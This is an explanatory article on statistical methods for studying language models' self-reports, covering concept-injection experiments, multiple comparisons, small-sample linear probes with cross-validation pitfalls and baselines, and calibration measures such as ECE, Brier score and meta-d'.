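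Excluding answers can matter even more. Suppose a strong injection makes 90 of 100 answers incoherent, and 5 of the remaining 10 name the concept. The success rate is 50% if the researchers drop the incoherent answers and 5% if they count them as failures. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* counts them as failures, while Lederman and Mahowald report naming rates among coherent answers. They also left out injection strengths at which fewer than 5% of answers were coherent at some layer, or at which detection peaked below 25%. The second rule selects strengths by their results, so the remaining detection rates can't represent all the strengths they tried. This matters less for their main question, whether a model that detects an injection can also identify the injected concept.

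The grading rule is also a choice. After the researchers removed the refusal direction from Gemma, the model scored 63.8% when it only had to claim a detection and 24.1% when it also had to name the concept. Both figures are informative, but a researcher who looks at both and reports only the higher one has searched over grading rules.

A researcher who collects data until the result becomes significant is searching over sample sizes. If the estimate follows a bell curve and the researcher runs a two-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%. Researchers can check the data along the way if they plan the checks and divide the 5% among them, for example by requiring p < 0.01 at each of five checks.

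Five wordings, two exclusion rules and two grading rules make 20 versions of an analysis, and running each at 32 layers makes 640. The number of possible versions matters even if the researcher doesn't run them all. Someone who sees disappointing results, drops the incoherent answers and stops there has run only two analyses, but would have tried other changes if the data had been different. No correction can account for the analyses that a person might have run.

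Preregistration deals with this by fixing the choices in advance. For an injection study, the plan should specify the layer, strength, wording, concepts, number of trials, exclusion rule, grading rule and test. Researchers who don't know the best layer can preregister the search itself, using a maximum-score test over a stated list of layers. A plan can't make a poor test informative, and it helps only if readers compare it with the published analysis.

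A full list of settings and their scores is useful even if the settings weren't planned in advance. Readers can count the tests, apply their own correction, and see whether other settings scored nearly as well as the best one. Luck is less likely to produce high scores across several neighbouring layers than at a single layer, at least when the model generated new answers for each layer. Lindsey published results for each layer, so readers can check this.

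### The case for free exploration

Strict rules can also cause studies to miss real effects. No theory predicted that layer 37 would work best in Gemma, and a team that had preregistered an early layer might have reported that the model detects nothing. Correcting for every comparison lowers the power to detect real effects, from 81% to 31% for a search over 32 layers in the earlier example. Some of the most useful findings, such as the effect of "Trial 30", come from results that nobody planned to examine. Bennett and colleagues argue for correction in the vast majority of brain-imaging studies, but they accept a looser threshold for choosing a region to test later in separate data.

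Researchers can therefore try as many settings as they like if they label the search as exploratory. But putting the word "exploratory" in a methods section isn't enough, because other people will quote the best score without it. The number of settings is harder to leave out if it appears beside the score, as in "45%, the best of 20 settings". The researchers in the invented study could report their result that way and then run the best setting once on 40 new concepts, which would add only 40 trials to the 800 already run.

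## Testing a probe trained on few examples

Training a probe is also a search, and a much larger one than trying 32 layers. Suppose researchers want to know whether they can tell from a model's activations that it is about to give a wrong answer. They record one layer's activations while the model answers 40 unrelated questions, 20 of them correctly, and train a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the layer has 4,096 activations, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe has about a hundred times as many weights as training examples.

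### Why training accuracy means nothing

With 4,096 weights, the probe can classify all 40 training examples correctly even if coin tosses decided the labels. If we code the labels as +1 and −1, each example gives one equation, which requires the probe's output to equal the label. That makes 40 equations with 4,096 unknowns. These have a solution for any set of labels unless one example's activations are a weighted sum of the others', which is very unlikely for 40 different texts.

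Thomas Cover published the general rule in 1965. For *p* points in *N* dimensions, a linear classifier without a threshold can reproduce

2 × Σ C(*p* − 1, *k*), for *k* from 0 to *N* − 1,

different labellings, where C counts combinations, as in the binomial test. The points must be in general position, which means that no set of *N* or fewer is linearly dependent. If *p* is no larger than *N*, the formula gives 2^*p*, which is every possible labelling. For 40 points that is about 1.1 trillion. A threshold counts as one extra dimension.

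A few thousand examples don't solve the problem. When there are twice as many points as dimensions, the classifier can still reproduce exactly half of all labellings. The fraction falls sharply near that ratio. Under a large-sample approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a probe with 4,096 activations and a threshold can fit more than 98% of all labellings of 8,000 examples, but only about 1% of those of 8,400.

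Having few examples also makes a real signal hard to find. Suppose the right and wrong answers form two round clouds of activations whose centres are four standard deviations apart. The best possible probe would be 97.7% accurate. A simple probe that takes the difference between the two class averages as its direction has an expected accuracy of about

Φ(*m*² / √(*m*² + *d*/*n*)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a point, *m* is half the distance between the centres (here 2), *d* is the number of independent activations and *n* is the number of training examples. With 4,096 activations, this gives 65% for 40 examples, 86% for 400 and 96% for 4,000. Real activations are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and probes do better than this. With 100 independent dimensions, 40 examples would already give 94%. But a probe that fails after training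 on 40 examples is still weak evidence that the information is absent.

### Cross-validation step by step

Only accuracy on examples outside the training data measures how well a probe generalizes. With 40 examples, researchers usually use cross-validation, and the order of its steps can affect the measured accuracy.

The first step is to split the 40 examples into five folds of eight, which leaves 32 for training each time. Examples from the same prompt or response have to stay in the same fold. Each fold should also contain four right and four wrong answers, for a reason explained under scoring.

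Everything the researchers learn from the data has to come from the training folds alone, including the mean and standard deviation used to put activations on a common scale, any reduction to fewer dimensions and any selection of activations. Scaling on all 40 examples usually does little harm because it ignores the labels. But using all 40 to select the activations that best predict the labels severely inflates the probe's measured accuracy. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the activations are independent noise. If a researcher uses all 40 examples to pick the 10 activations most closely related to the labels before starting cross-validation, the probe will typically score over 90%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues' classifier did equally well on random numbers for the same reason.

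Tuning also belongs inside the training folds. Most probes have a penalty that keeps the weights small, and researchers have to choose its strength. In nested cross-validation, they divide the 32 training examples into inner folds, pick the strength that works best across those folds, retrain on all 32 and only then score the eight test examples. With four inner folds and six candidate strengths, the whole procedure trains 125 probes, which takes little time for a linear probe.

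*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) shows how trying many analyses on a small data set can produce a high score by chance. Varoquaux took one person's brain scans, recorded while the person looked at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest score was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

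### Scoring, and the trap in leave-one-out

Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a probe on 39 of the 40 examples, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this for each example. It appeals to people with little data because each probe trains on nearly all of it. But a classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common training label scores 0% on this test, when it should score 50%. Holding out a right answer leaves 19 right and 20 wrong answers in the training data, so the classifier predicts "wrong". Holding out a wrong answer reverses the counts, so it predicts "right".

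*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that holding out an example moves the average training label away from that example's label, so the correlation between the training average and the test label is exactly −1. This affects real classifiers because their predictions move towards the training average when they find little signal. On random data, where the AUROC should average 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions moved less towards the training average, averaged 0.48.

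The bias can hide real signals. On 49 public data sets, correcting it raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Each time an example is held out, the correction also removes a random training example of the opposite class, which leaves 19 of each class in the example above. Folds with identical class proportions also remove the bias. In Austin and colleagues' simulations, leaving out one example of each class at a time gave an average AUROC of 0.50. The bias also favours weak penalties over strong ones, so it can distort tuning as well as the final score.

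Comparing a leave-one-out AUROC directly with 0.5 is a mistake, because the score is biased. A permutation test is still valid if it repeats the entire procedure for each shuffle of the labels, since the shuffled scores have the same bias.

For accuracy, researchers can count the right answers across all folds. For AUROC, pooling scores across folds means comparing scores from different probes, which may not share a scale. Computing AUROC within each fold avoids this problem, but a fold with four examples of each class has only 16 pairs to compare.

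### Why the spread between folds is not an error bar

Suppose the probe is tested on five folds of eight examples each and gets 7, 6, 5, 7 and 5 right, for a total of 30 out of 40, or 75%. Many papers would add an error bar based on the spread of the five scores, which here gives a standard error of 5.6 points. If the probe had got six right in every fold, the total would be the same, but the standard error would be zero.

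Five scores are too few to estimate a spread well, and they aren't independent, because any two of the five probes share 24 of their 32 training examples. To measure the consequences, Varoquaux simulated data on which a linear classifier had a true accuracy of about 75%. He compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples, and repeated this 1,000 times.

| Method | Examples | Error bar from the spread between folds | Actual error |
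|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 points |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | ±7.4 points | ±10.3 points |
| 50 random splits | 30 | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |
| 50 random splits | 100 | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |

Repeated random splits give slightly more accurate scores than leave-one-out but far more misleading error bars. A researcher can keep shortening the bars by adding splits, even though the number of examples stays the same. Varoquaux's rule of thumb is to expect errors of ±15 points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, with larger errors if the examples are correlated.

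Most of this error comes from testing on few examples. Varoquaux repeated the simulation with a perfect classifier that needed no training, and the errors were very similar. A Wilson interval on the pooled predictions is therefore a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty. For 30 correct predictions out of 40, it runs from 60% to 86%.

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion with real data in *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression*. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half of whom had depression. A classifier trained on most of the scans was 61% accurate. They imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, and varied the amounts of training and test data separately.

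| What was small | Accuracy with 20 people | Accuracy with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data (leave-one-out) | 10% to 95%, SD 15 | 35% to 81%, SD 6 |
| Training data only (300 test cases) | 32% to 69%, SD 7.1 | 51% to 70%, SD 3.0 |
| Test data only (1,254 training cases) | 35% to 95%, SD 10 | 51% to 79%, SD 4 |

Small training sets sometimes produced poor classifiers, but they never made accuracy look much higher than it was. Small test sets sometimes did, which probably helps explain why small studies of depression had reported accuracies of 80% or more, while 49 teams in a 2018 competition got only 60% to 65% on a large test set. Small test sets can also make accuracy look too low, but journals are less likely to publish low scores.

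Researchers who study language models can often get more test examples more easily than neuroscientists can, because each one may need only another question. If labels are easy to get, it makes sense to train on the 40 examples and test on a few hundred new ones. A test needs about 155 independent examples to have 80% power to detect a true accuracy of 60% when chance is 50%.

Comparing two probes can take many more examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that common probing data sets range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. They recommend a pilot study that runs both probes, for example on two different models. To check whether a test set is large enough, they repeatedly draw subsets of it, run McNemar's test on each and aim for a significant difference in at least 80% of them. This works best with a large pool of labelled examples,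 since subsets drawn from only 40 examples reflect the peculiarities of those 40. If the pilot shows a difference of only half a percentage point, they suggest considering that there may be no real difference.

### What a probe should beat

A good score on new examples rules out pure overfitting, but it can still have several causes. Each of the usual baselines rules out a different one.

| Baseline | What changes | What beating it rules out | What it leaves open |
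|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Labels move at random between examples | Luck and overfitting | The probe may recognise words or prompts |
| Control task | Each word or prompt gets a random label and keeps it | Memorising words or prompts as the whole explanation | The property may be easy to read from the input |
| Random weights | The same architecture without its training | The input and architecture as the whole explanation | The model may not use the information |

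Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

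A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The most popular remedy was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

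Control tasks are useful only if words, prompts or positions recur across examples. If all 40 examples are unrelated, giving each one a random label is the same as shuffling the labels. The control also becomes trivial with a grouped split, because the probe can't memorise the random label of a prompt that appears only in the test data.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to positions in a model's chain of reasoning. Its probes predicted whether an activation from the chain would recover the answer when the researchers patched it into another run. Activations from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, to test whether the probe could separate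 successes from failures at the same point in the chain. The control probes used the same folds and penalties as the real ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the within-position control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

### The dispute over selectivity

Accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, because memorising is easier when word identity is easy to read from a layer. Barez and colleagues, who still present selectivity as a standard check, therefore go too far when they write that a high value indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. Hewitt and Liang noticed this dependence when they compared two layers of ELMo. The first gave slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The second layer might represent parts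 of speech better, or word identity might just be harder to read from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a sharper conflict between a control-task result and other experiments. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested that it was the most selective. The paper's explanation is that, even with random labels, the probe may not be solely responsible for the control score.

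*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to the design of the control task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which makes the task unlike language.

These objections are good reasons not to rank layers or models by selectivity. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between two probes on the same activations, since both have the same information about word identity.

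### The same network with random weights

To test whether a result depends on the model's training, researchers can train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Shuffled labels and control tasks can't show this. Méloux and colleagues turned the comparison into a significance test by probing many copies with different random weights and counting how many score at least as high as the trained network. They calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

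The study applied the test to BERT, a language model from 2018, using film reviews labelled as positive or negative. It averaged the activations for each text, trained a linear probe at every layer and used 10-fold cross-validation on 1,000 texts. Probes at every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes at the same layer of the random networks.

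A random network still turns different words into different activations, so the average activation carries information about which words a review contains. Words like "awful" and "superb" reveal a lot about sentiment, and a probe can learn from the labels which sentiment they indicate, even if the network never learned it.

The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it may appear, particularly in the 2025 version of the paper, which used 20 random networks. The smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer had to score higher than all 20 to be significant at the 5% level. A trained layer that scores higher than 97% of all possible random networks would fail to do this 46% of the time, and the test would miss the difference.

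The revised version of November 2026 uses 100 random networks and states the limit. The smallest possible p-value is now 1/101, or about 0.01, and a layer can be significant even if four random networks match it. The layer in the example would pass 82% of the time. The sentiment result did not change, which makes it more convincing. But the trained model's advantage over the random networks clearly grew in the later layers, so the data don't show that training added nothing. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value below 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks. A test on the maximum score across layers would need fewer, if the layers are first put on a common scale.

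In two further experiments, the trained model did beat random networks. Méloux and colleagues used 500 sentences to train probes to identify parts of speech in BERT. The probes did significantly better than probes of random networks only in the middle layers. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words before the first layer, and remains after passing through random layers.

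The geography experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers had random weights. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. At the last layer, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. The gap is this large partly because the random networks differed little from each other, and it doesn't mean that the later layers added much geographical information.

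Randomising all of a network's weights tests whether training as a whole made the property easier to decode, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests what the later layers added. A paper that reports a random-network baseline therefore needs to state which weights the researchers randomised.

### Decodable, computed and used

A probe that beats random guessing shows that a property is decodable. If it also beats probes on random networks, training made the property easier to decode, which suggests that the model computed something about it instead of passing on the input. Neither result shows that the model uses the property to produce its answers. In Ferrara's experiment, probes detected alterations that the models' answers did not reveal.

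Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and checking whether the model's answers change. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing (2021) removes it by training a linear probe, deleting the direction the probe found from the activations, and repeating both steps until new linear probes can no longer find the information.

If deleting the information a probe reads doesn't change the model's answers, the model may still use that information. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example of a system that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains a 1. A probe can read the input from either place. Deleting only one copy doesn't change the output, because the other is enough to produce it. Only deleting both shows that the system uses them.

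The direction of a probe trained on few examples may be mostly noise. In the earlier calculation with 40 examples and 4,096 independent activations, the probe was 65% accurate, but the correlation between its direction and the true one was only about 0.19. Deleting the probe's direction would leave the centres of the two classes 98% as far apart as before. If the model's answers stayed the same after that, we would learn almost nothing about whether the model uses the information.

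## Reading calibration curves and stated confidence

Scoring a self-report as right or wrong ignores how sure the model was. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage with each answer, or read the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are right, so that 70% of answers given with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model's confidence can have either property without the other.

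### Building the curve

Suppose the model in the invented study also states, after each of its 40 answers, how likely it is to be right, and uses four values ten times each:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | 95% range if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 points | 0% to 60% |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 points | 20% to 80% |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 20 points | 40% to 100% |
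| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points | 70% to 100% |

A calibration curve plots the share of correct answers against the stated confidence. Apart from sampling variation, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the model looks overconfident. When a model states many different confidence values, researchers group them into bins and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence.

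The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In the table, the ECE is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15.

### Why small samples look miscalibrated

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of zero. Suppose it gives four answers with 50% confidence. It gets two right with probability 6/16, for a gap of 0 between accuracy and confidence. It gets one or three right with probability 8/16, for a gap of 0.25, and none or all four with probability 2/16, for a gap of 0.5. The average gap is 0.19. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so bins with accuracy above their confidence can't cancel out bins with accuracy below it.

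Near 50% confidence, this spurious gap is roughly 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of answers in the bin, so halving it takes four times as many answers. If 40 answers from a calibrated model were spread evenly over ten bins, the ECE would average 0.16. With the four bins in the table, it would average 0.10, and about 22% of such studies would produce an ECE of 0.15 or more. The model's ECE of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

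Consistency bars, which Bröcker and Smith proposed for weather forecasts in 2007, show the same thing on the curve. To draw them, the analyst treats every stated confidence as the true probability of being right, simulates the outcomes many times, and plots the range of simulated accuracies in each bin. (The full method also resamples the confidence values, so bin sizes vary.) The last column of the table gives such ranges, and all four observed accuracies fall inside them.

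Researchers can also subtract the bias. The simplest way is to subtract the average ECE of the simulated calibrated model, which leaves 0.05 here. This overcorrects if the model really is miscalibrated, because luck adds less to a gap that is already large. There is a more exact correction for squared gaps. If a bin's true accuracy is *p*, sampling variation adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n_b* to the expected squared gap, and

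acc(*b*) × (1 − acc(*b*)) / (*n_b* − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of that amount. The average squared gap in the table is 0.025 and the average correction is 0.024, so almost nothing remains. The correction makes some bins negative, and setting those to zero before averaging would bring the bias back.

### Choosing the bins

Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 60% on 20 answers, of which 8 are right, and 70% on another 20, of which 18 are right. Each group has a gap of 20 points, but in a single bin containing both, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%. Narrow bins reveal such patterns but increase the bias. With one answer per bin, a calibrated model whose stated confidence is 50% always has a gap of 50 points.

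Bins of equal width are easy to read but can be nearly empty. Bins with equal numbers of answers avoid this, although one bin may cover a wide range of confidence. Empty bins have no weight in the ECE, so a low ECE gives no information about calibration at confidence levels the model never used.

Language models leave much of the confidence scale unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. That value would account for about 0.14 of its ECE of 0.15. With data like these, it is better to treat each common value as its own group than to use bins, where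 the choice of boundaries determines whether 90 and 95 are grouped together.

Even a large sample can leave some bins nearly empty. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, ran 10,000 trials with GPT-5 on each of two tasks, using a five-point scale. GPT-5 chose the lowest point only once in each task, and they left those two answers off the curve.

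### Simpler summaries for small samples

The average gap, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy, needs no bins. In the table it is 60% − 45% = 15 points. A calibrated model with these stated confidences would get 24 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and would get 18 or fewer only about 2% of the time. This is much better evidence of overconfidence than the ECE gave, even though both equal 0.15, because the average gap keeps the direction of each error and so lets random errors cancel out. Real miscalibration can cancel out too, so a model that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others can have an average gap of zero. Adjusting for clustering with the earlier design effect of 2.2 raises the 2% to about 7%.

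A logistic fit adds one more number. It assumes that

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)],

where *q* is the stated confidence and *p* is the probability of being right. Perfect calibration means *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the model's confidence varies more than its accuracy justifies, and if *b* is 0, confidence has no relationship to accuracy. Stated values of 0% and 100% have to be moved slightly inwards, because their logarithms are infinite.

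For the invented data, *a* is −0.60 with a standard error of 0.39, and *b* is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.32. The 95% interval for *b* runs from about 0.1 to 1.3, so the model's confidence could be almost uninformative or properly spread out. With 400 answers distributed the same way, the standard error of *b* would be 0.10, and the fit would be worth reporting.

Forty answers are enough to estimate the average gap, but not much else. A few hundred are enough for the logistic fit. A five-bin curve with each bin accurate to within 10 points requires nearly 500, and more if the answers are clustered.

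### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose the model states 45% confidence every time and gets 18 of 40 answers right. Its curve is a single point on the diagonal, and its ECE and average gap are both zero. But its confidence doesn't help you decide which of the 40 answers to trust.

Servajean and Servajean describe the opposite case, a participant who states 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. These ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but the calibration is terrible.

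The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC of confidence, with right answers as positives and wrong answers as negatives. The model that always states 45% has an AUROC of 0.5. For the model in the table, there are 18 × 22 = 396 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 235 of them and the same confidence in 86, which count half, so the AUROC is 278/396, or 0.70. Its standard error is about 0.08 if the answers are independent, so the data suggest some discrimination but give only a rough estimate of how much.

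The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better and always stating 50% gives 0.25. If answers in a bin share the same stated confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

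| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.70 |
| Always states 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The two Brier scores are nearly equal, although only one model's confidence helps readers judge which answers to trust. The total score has no small-sample bias because it doesn't use bins, but its reliability and resolution components are calculated from bins and are biased upward. With ten answers in each of four bins, reliability would average about 0.019 instead of zero for a calibrated model, and so would resolution for a model whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

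ECE and the Brier score can also rank models in opposite orders. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two models. The first always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first has the better ECE, 0 against 0.16, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.074 against 0.090. A user could also reject all of the second model's wrong answers by ignoring those with 60% confidence.

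### Meta-d' and the ratio to d'

The AUROC of confidence depends partly on how well the model does the task. In signal detection theory, an observer should be most confident when the evidence is far from the threshold. If d' is small, most of the evidence lies close to the threshold, so even the best possible confidence ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones well. If the threshold is neutral, the bell curves are equally wide, and confidence exactly follows the distance from the threshold, the AUROC is about 0.66 when d' is 1 and 0.80 when d' is 2. A model may therefore have a higher AUROC just because its task is easier.

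Meta-d' is a measure from psychology that allows for this. As Servajean and Servajean explain, it is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. In an injection study, d' comes from the "yes" and "no" answers, and meta-d' comes from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both are in the same units, so researchers can divide meta-d' by d'. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information becomes available between the answer and the rating.

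The ratio of meta-d' to d' becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, which is common in studies of self-reports. With 50 injected and 50 control trials and rates near 50%, d' has a standard error of about 0.25. If the true d' is 0.2, an estimate one standard error too low is −0.05 and one standard error too high is 0.45. Even if researchers knew that meta-d' was exactly 0.2, the ratio would be −4 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. If d' and meta-d' were both 2, estimates of d' one standard error too low and too high would give ratios of 1.18 and 0.87.

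Meta-d' is also uncertain, since it depends on how right and wrong answers are distributed over several levels of confidence. If a model makes only three mistakes, the estimate depends heavily on the confidence of those three answers. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), who present software for these measures in *METASIGNAL*, warn that ratios can become unstable with small samples, rarely used confidence levels or denominators near zero. In their demonstration, they simulate 800 trials of an ideal observer, whose true ratio is 1, and get an estimate of 0.955. When d' is below about 1 or there are only a few dozen trials, it is safer to report d' and the AUROC of confidence separately.

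The ratio of meta-d' to d' has no clear meaning for open-ended questions, even with many trials. Cacioli points out that d' requires a choice between two alternatives, such as "yes" and "no", and a model that names a capital city makes no such choice. If researchers treat correctness as the signal and confidence as the response, d' and meta-d' come from the same table, which forces their ratio towards 1. Cacioli instead divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. In the invented study, the result is 10%, but about half of that comes from the small-sample bias in mutual information described earlier.

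### Three studies from 2026

Servajean and Servajean used tasks with two possible answers, so the ratio is well defined. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (20,000 trials), whether it came from speech or writing (10,000), and whether someone had removed a "the" from it (10,000). They rated their confidence after each answer. All nine ratios were between 0.5 and 1. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of either other model, but its lead in the ratio was too small or too uncertain to count as a practical difference. The ranking also changed with the task, so a model's ratio on one task is a poor predictor of its ratio on another.

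Dai and Wang tested whether the confidence scale matters. Each model answered about 3,100 questions and rated its confidence on scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100. For all seven models in this comparison, the ratio meta-d'/d' was highest on the 0–20 scale, 0.03 to 0.08 higher than on the 0–100 scale. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered the ratio more. GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, as its ratings stayed bunched near the top. With the unusual range 3–38, up to 21% of one model's ratings fell clearly outside the range.

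The bunching is well established, but the advantage of the 0–20 scale is less certain. Dai and Wang calculated both d' and meta-d' from how often right and wrong answers exceeded a confidence threshold, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to their ratio. One of their two thresholds was 0.9 after rescaling. Only the top value exceeds 0.9 on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, but 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale. This may explain some of the 0–20 scale's advantage. Comparing the AUROC of confidence across scales would avoid both problems.

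In Cacioli's study, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. At temperature 1, on one of the two question sets, the AUROC of confidence ranged from 0.76 for Gemma-2 to 0.85 for the base version of Llama-3. Keeping only the most confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma-2 and from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3.

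The first two versions of the paper also reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with the four models ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. This was largely a scoring error. The automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. After a partial correction, the rank correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one question set and was 0 on the other. The original result was weak evidence anyway, since two unrelated rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of being exact opposites, regardless of the number of trials per model.

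The correction also affects an earlier paper on three of the same models, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which compared ECE with signal-detection fits. Cacioli found that ECE slightly favoured Llama-3-Instruct over Mistral (0.089 against 0.112), while a version of d' that allows the curves to differ in width was much higher for Mistral (1.97 against 1.39). With the corrected answers and different bins, Llama-3-Instruct scores higher on that version of d' too (1.35 against 1.12). The later paper also reverses the earlier finding on curve widths for the base version of Llama-3, whose evidence now varies more for wrong answers than for right ones. ECE and d' still measure different things, but these examples are too sensitive to scoring and binning to show which model has the better confidence.

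### A constant answer with varying confidence

In Ferrara's eight-model comparison, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that its computation had not changed, but its confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 on the 94 readable altered trials and 0.86 on the 96 readable controls. The AUROC was 0.647, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.72.

Because the model always gave the same answer, it was right on every control trial and wrong on every altered one. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence is therefore also the AUROC for separating control from altered trials. The model's confidence contained information about which trials were altered, but it was badly calibrated, averaging about 74% when only 51% of the answers were right.

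This was the highest figure among eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for testing all eight. The next highest was 0.587, for GLM-4-9B, and no other model was clearly above chance. Picking the highest of eight can't by itself explain the result. If the interval is right, the p-value is about 0.0001, or 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction for eight models.

Clustering is a bigger concern, because the interval treats all 190 answers as independent when they come from 24 questions, each with up to four altered and four control trials. The models ran at temperature 0 and nothing was altered on control trials, so the four control answers to a question should be nearly identical. If all the answers to a question were identical within each condition, the standard error would double, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.80, and the p-value would be about 0.06 before any correction for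 the eight models. Every question appears in both conditions, so a paired analysis might recover some of that precision.

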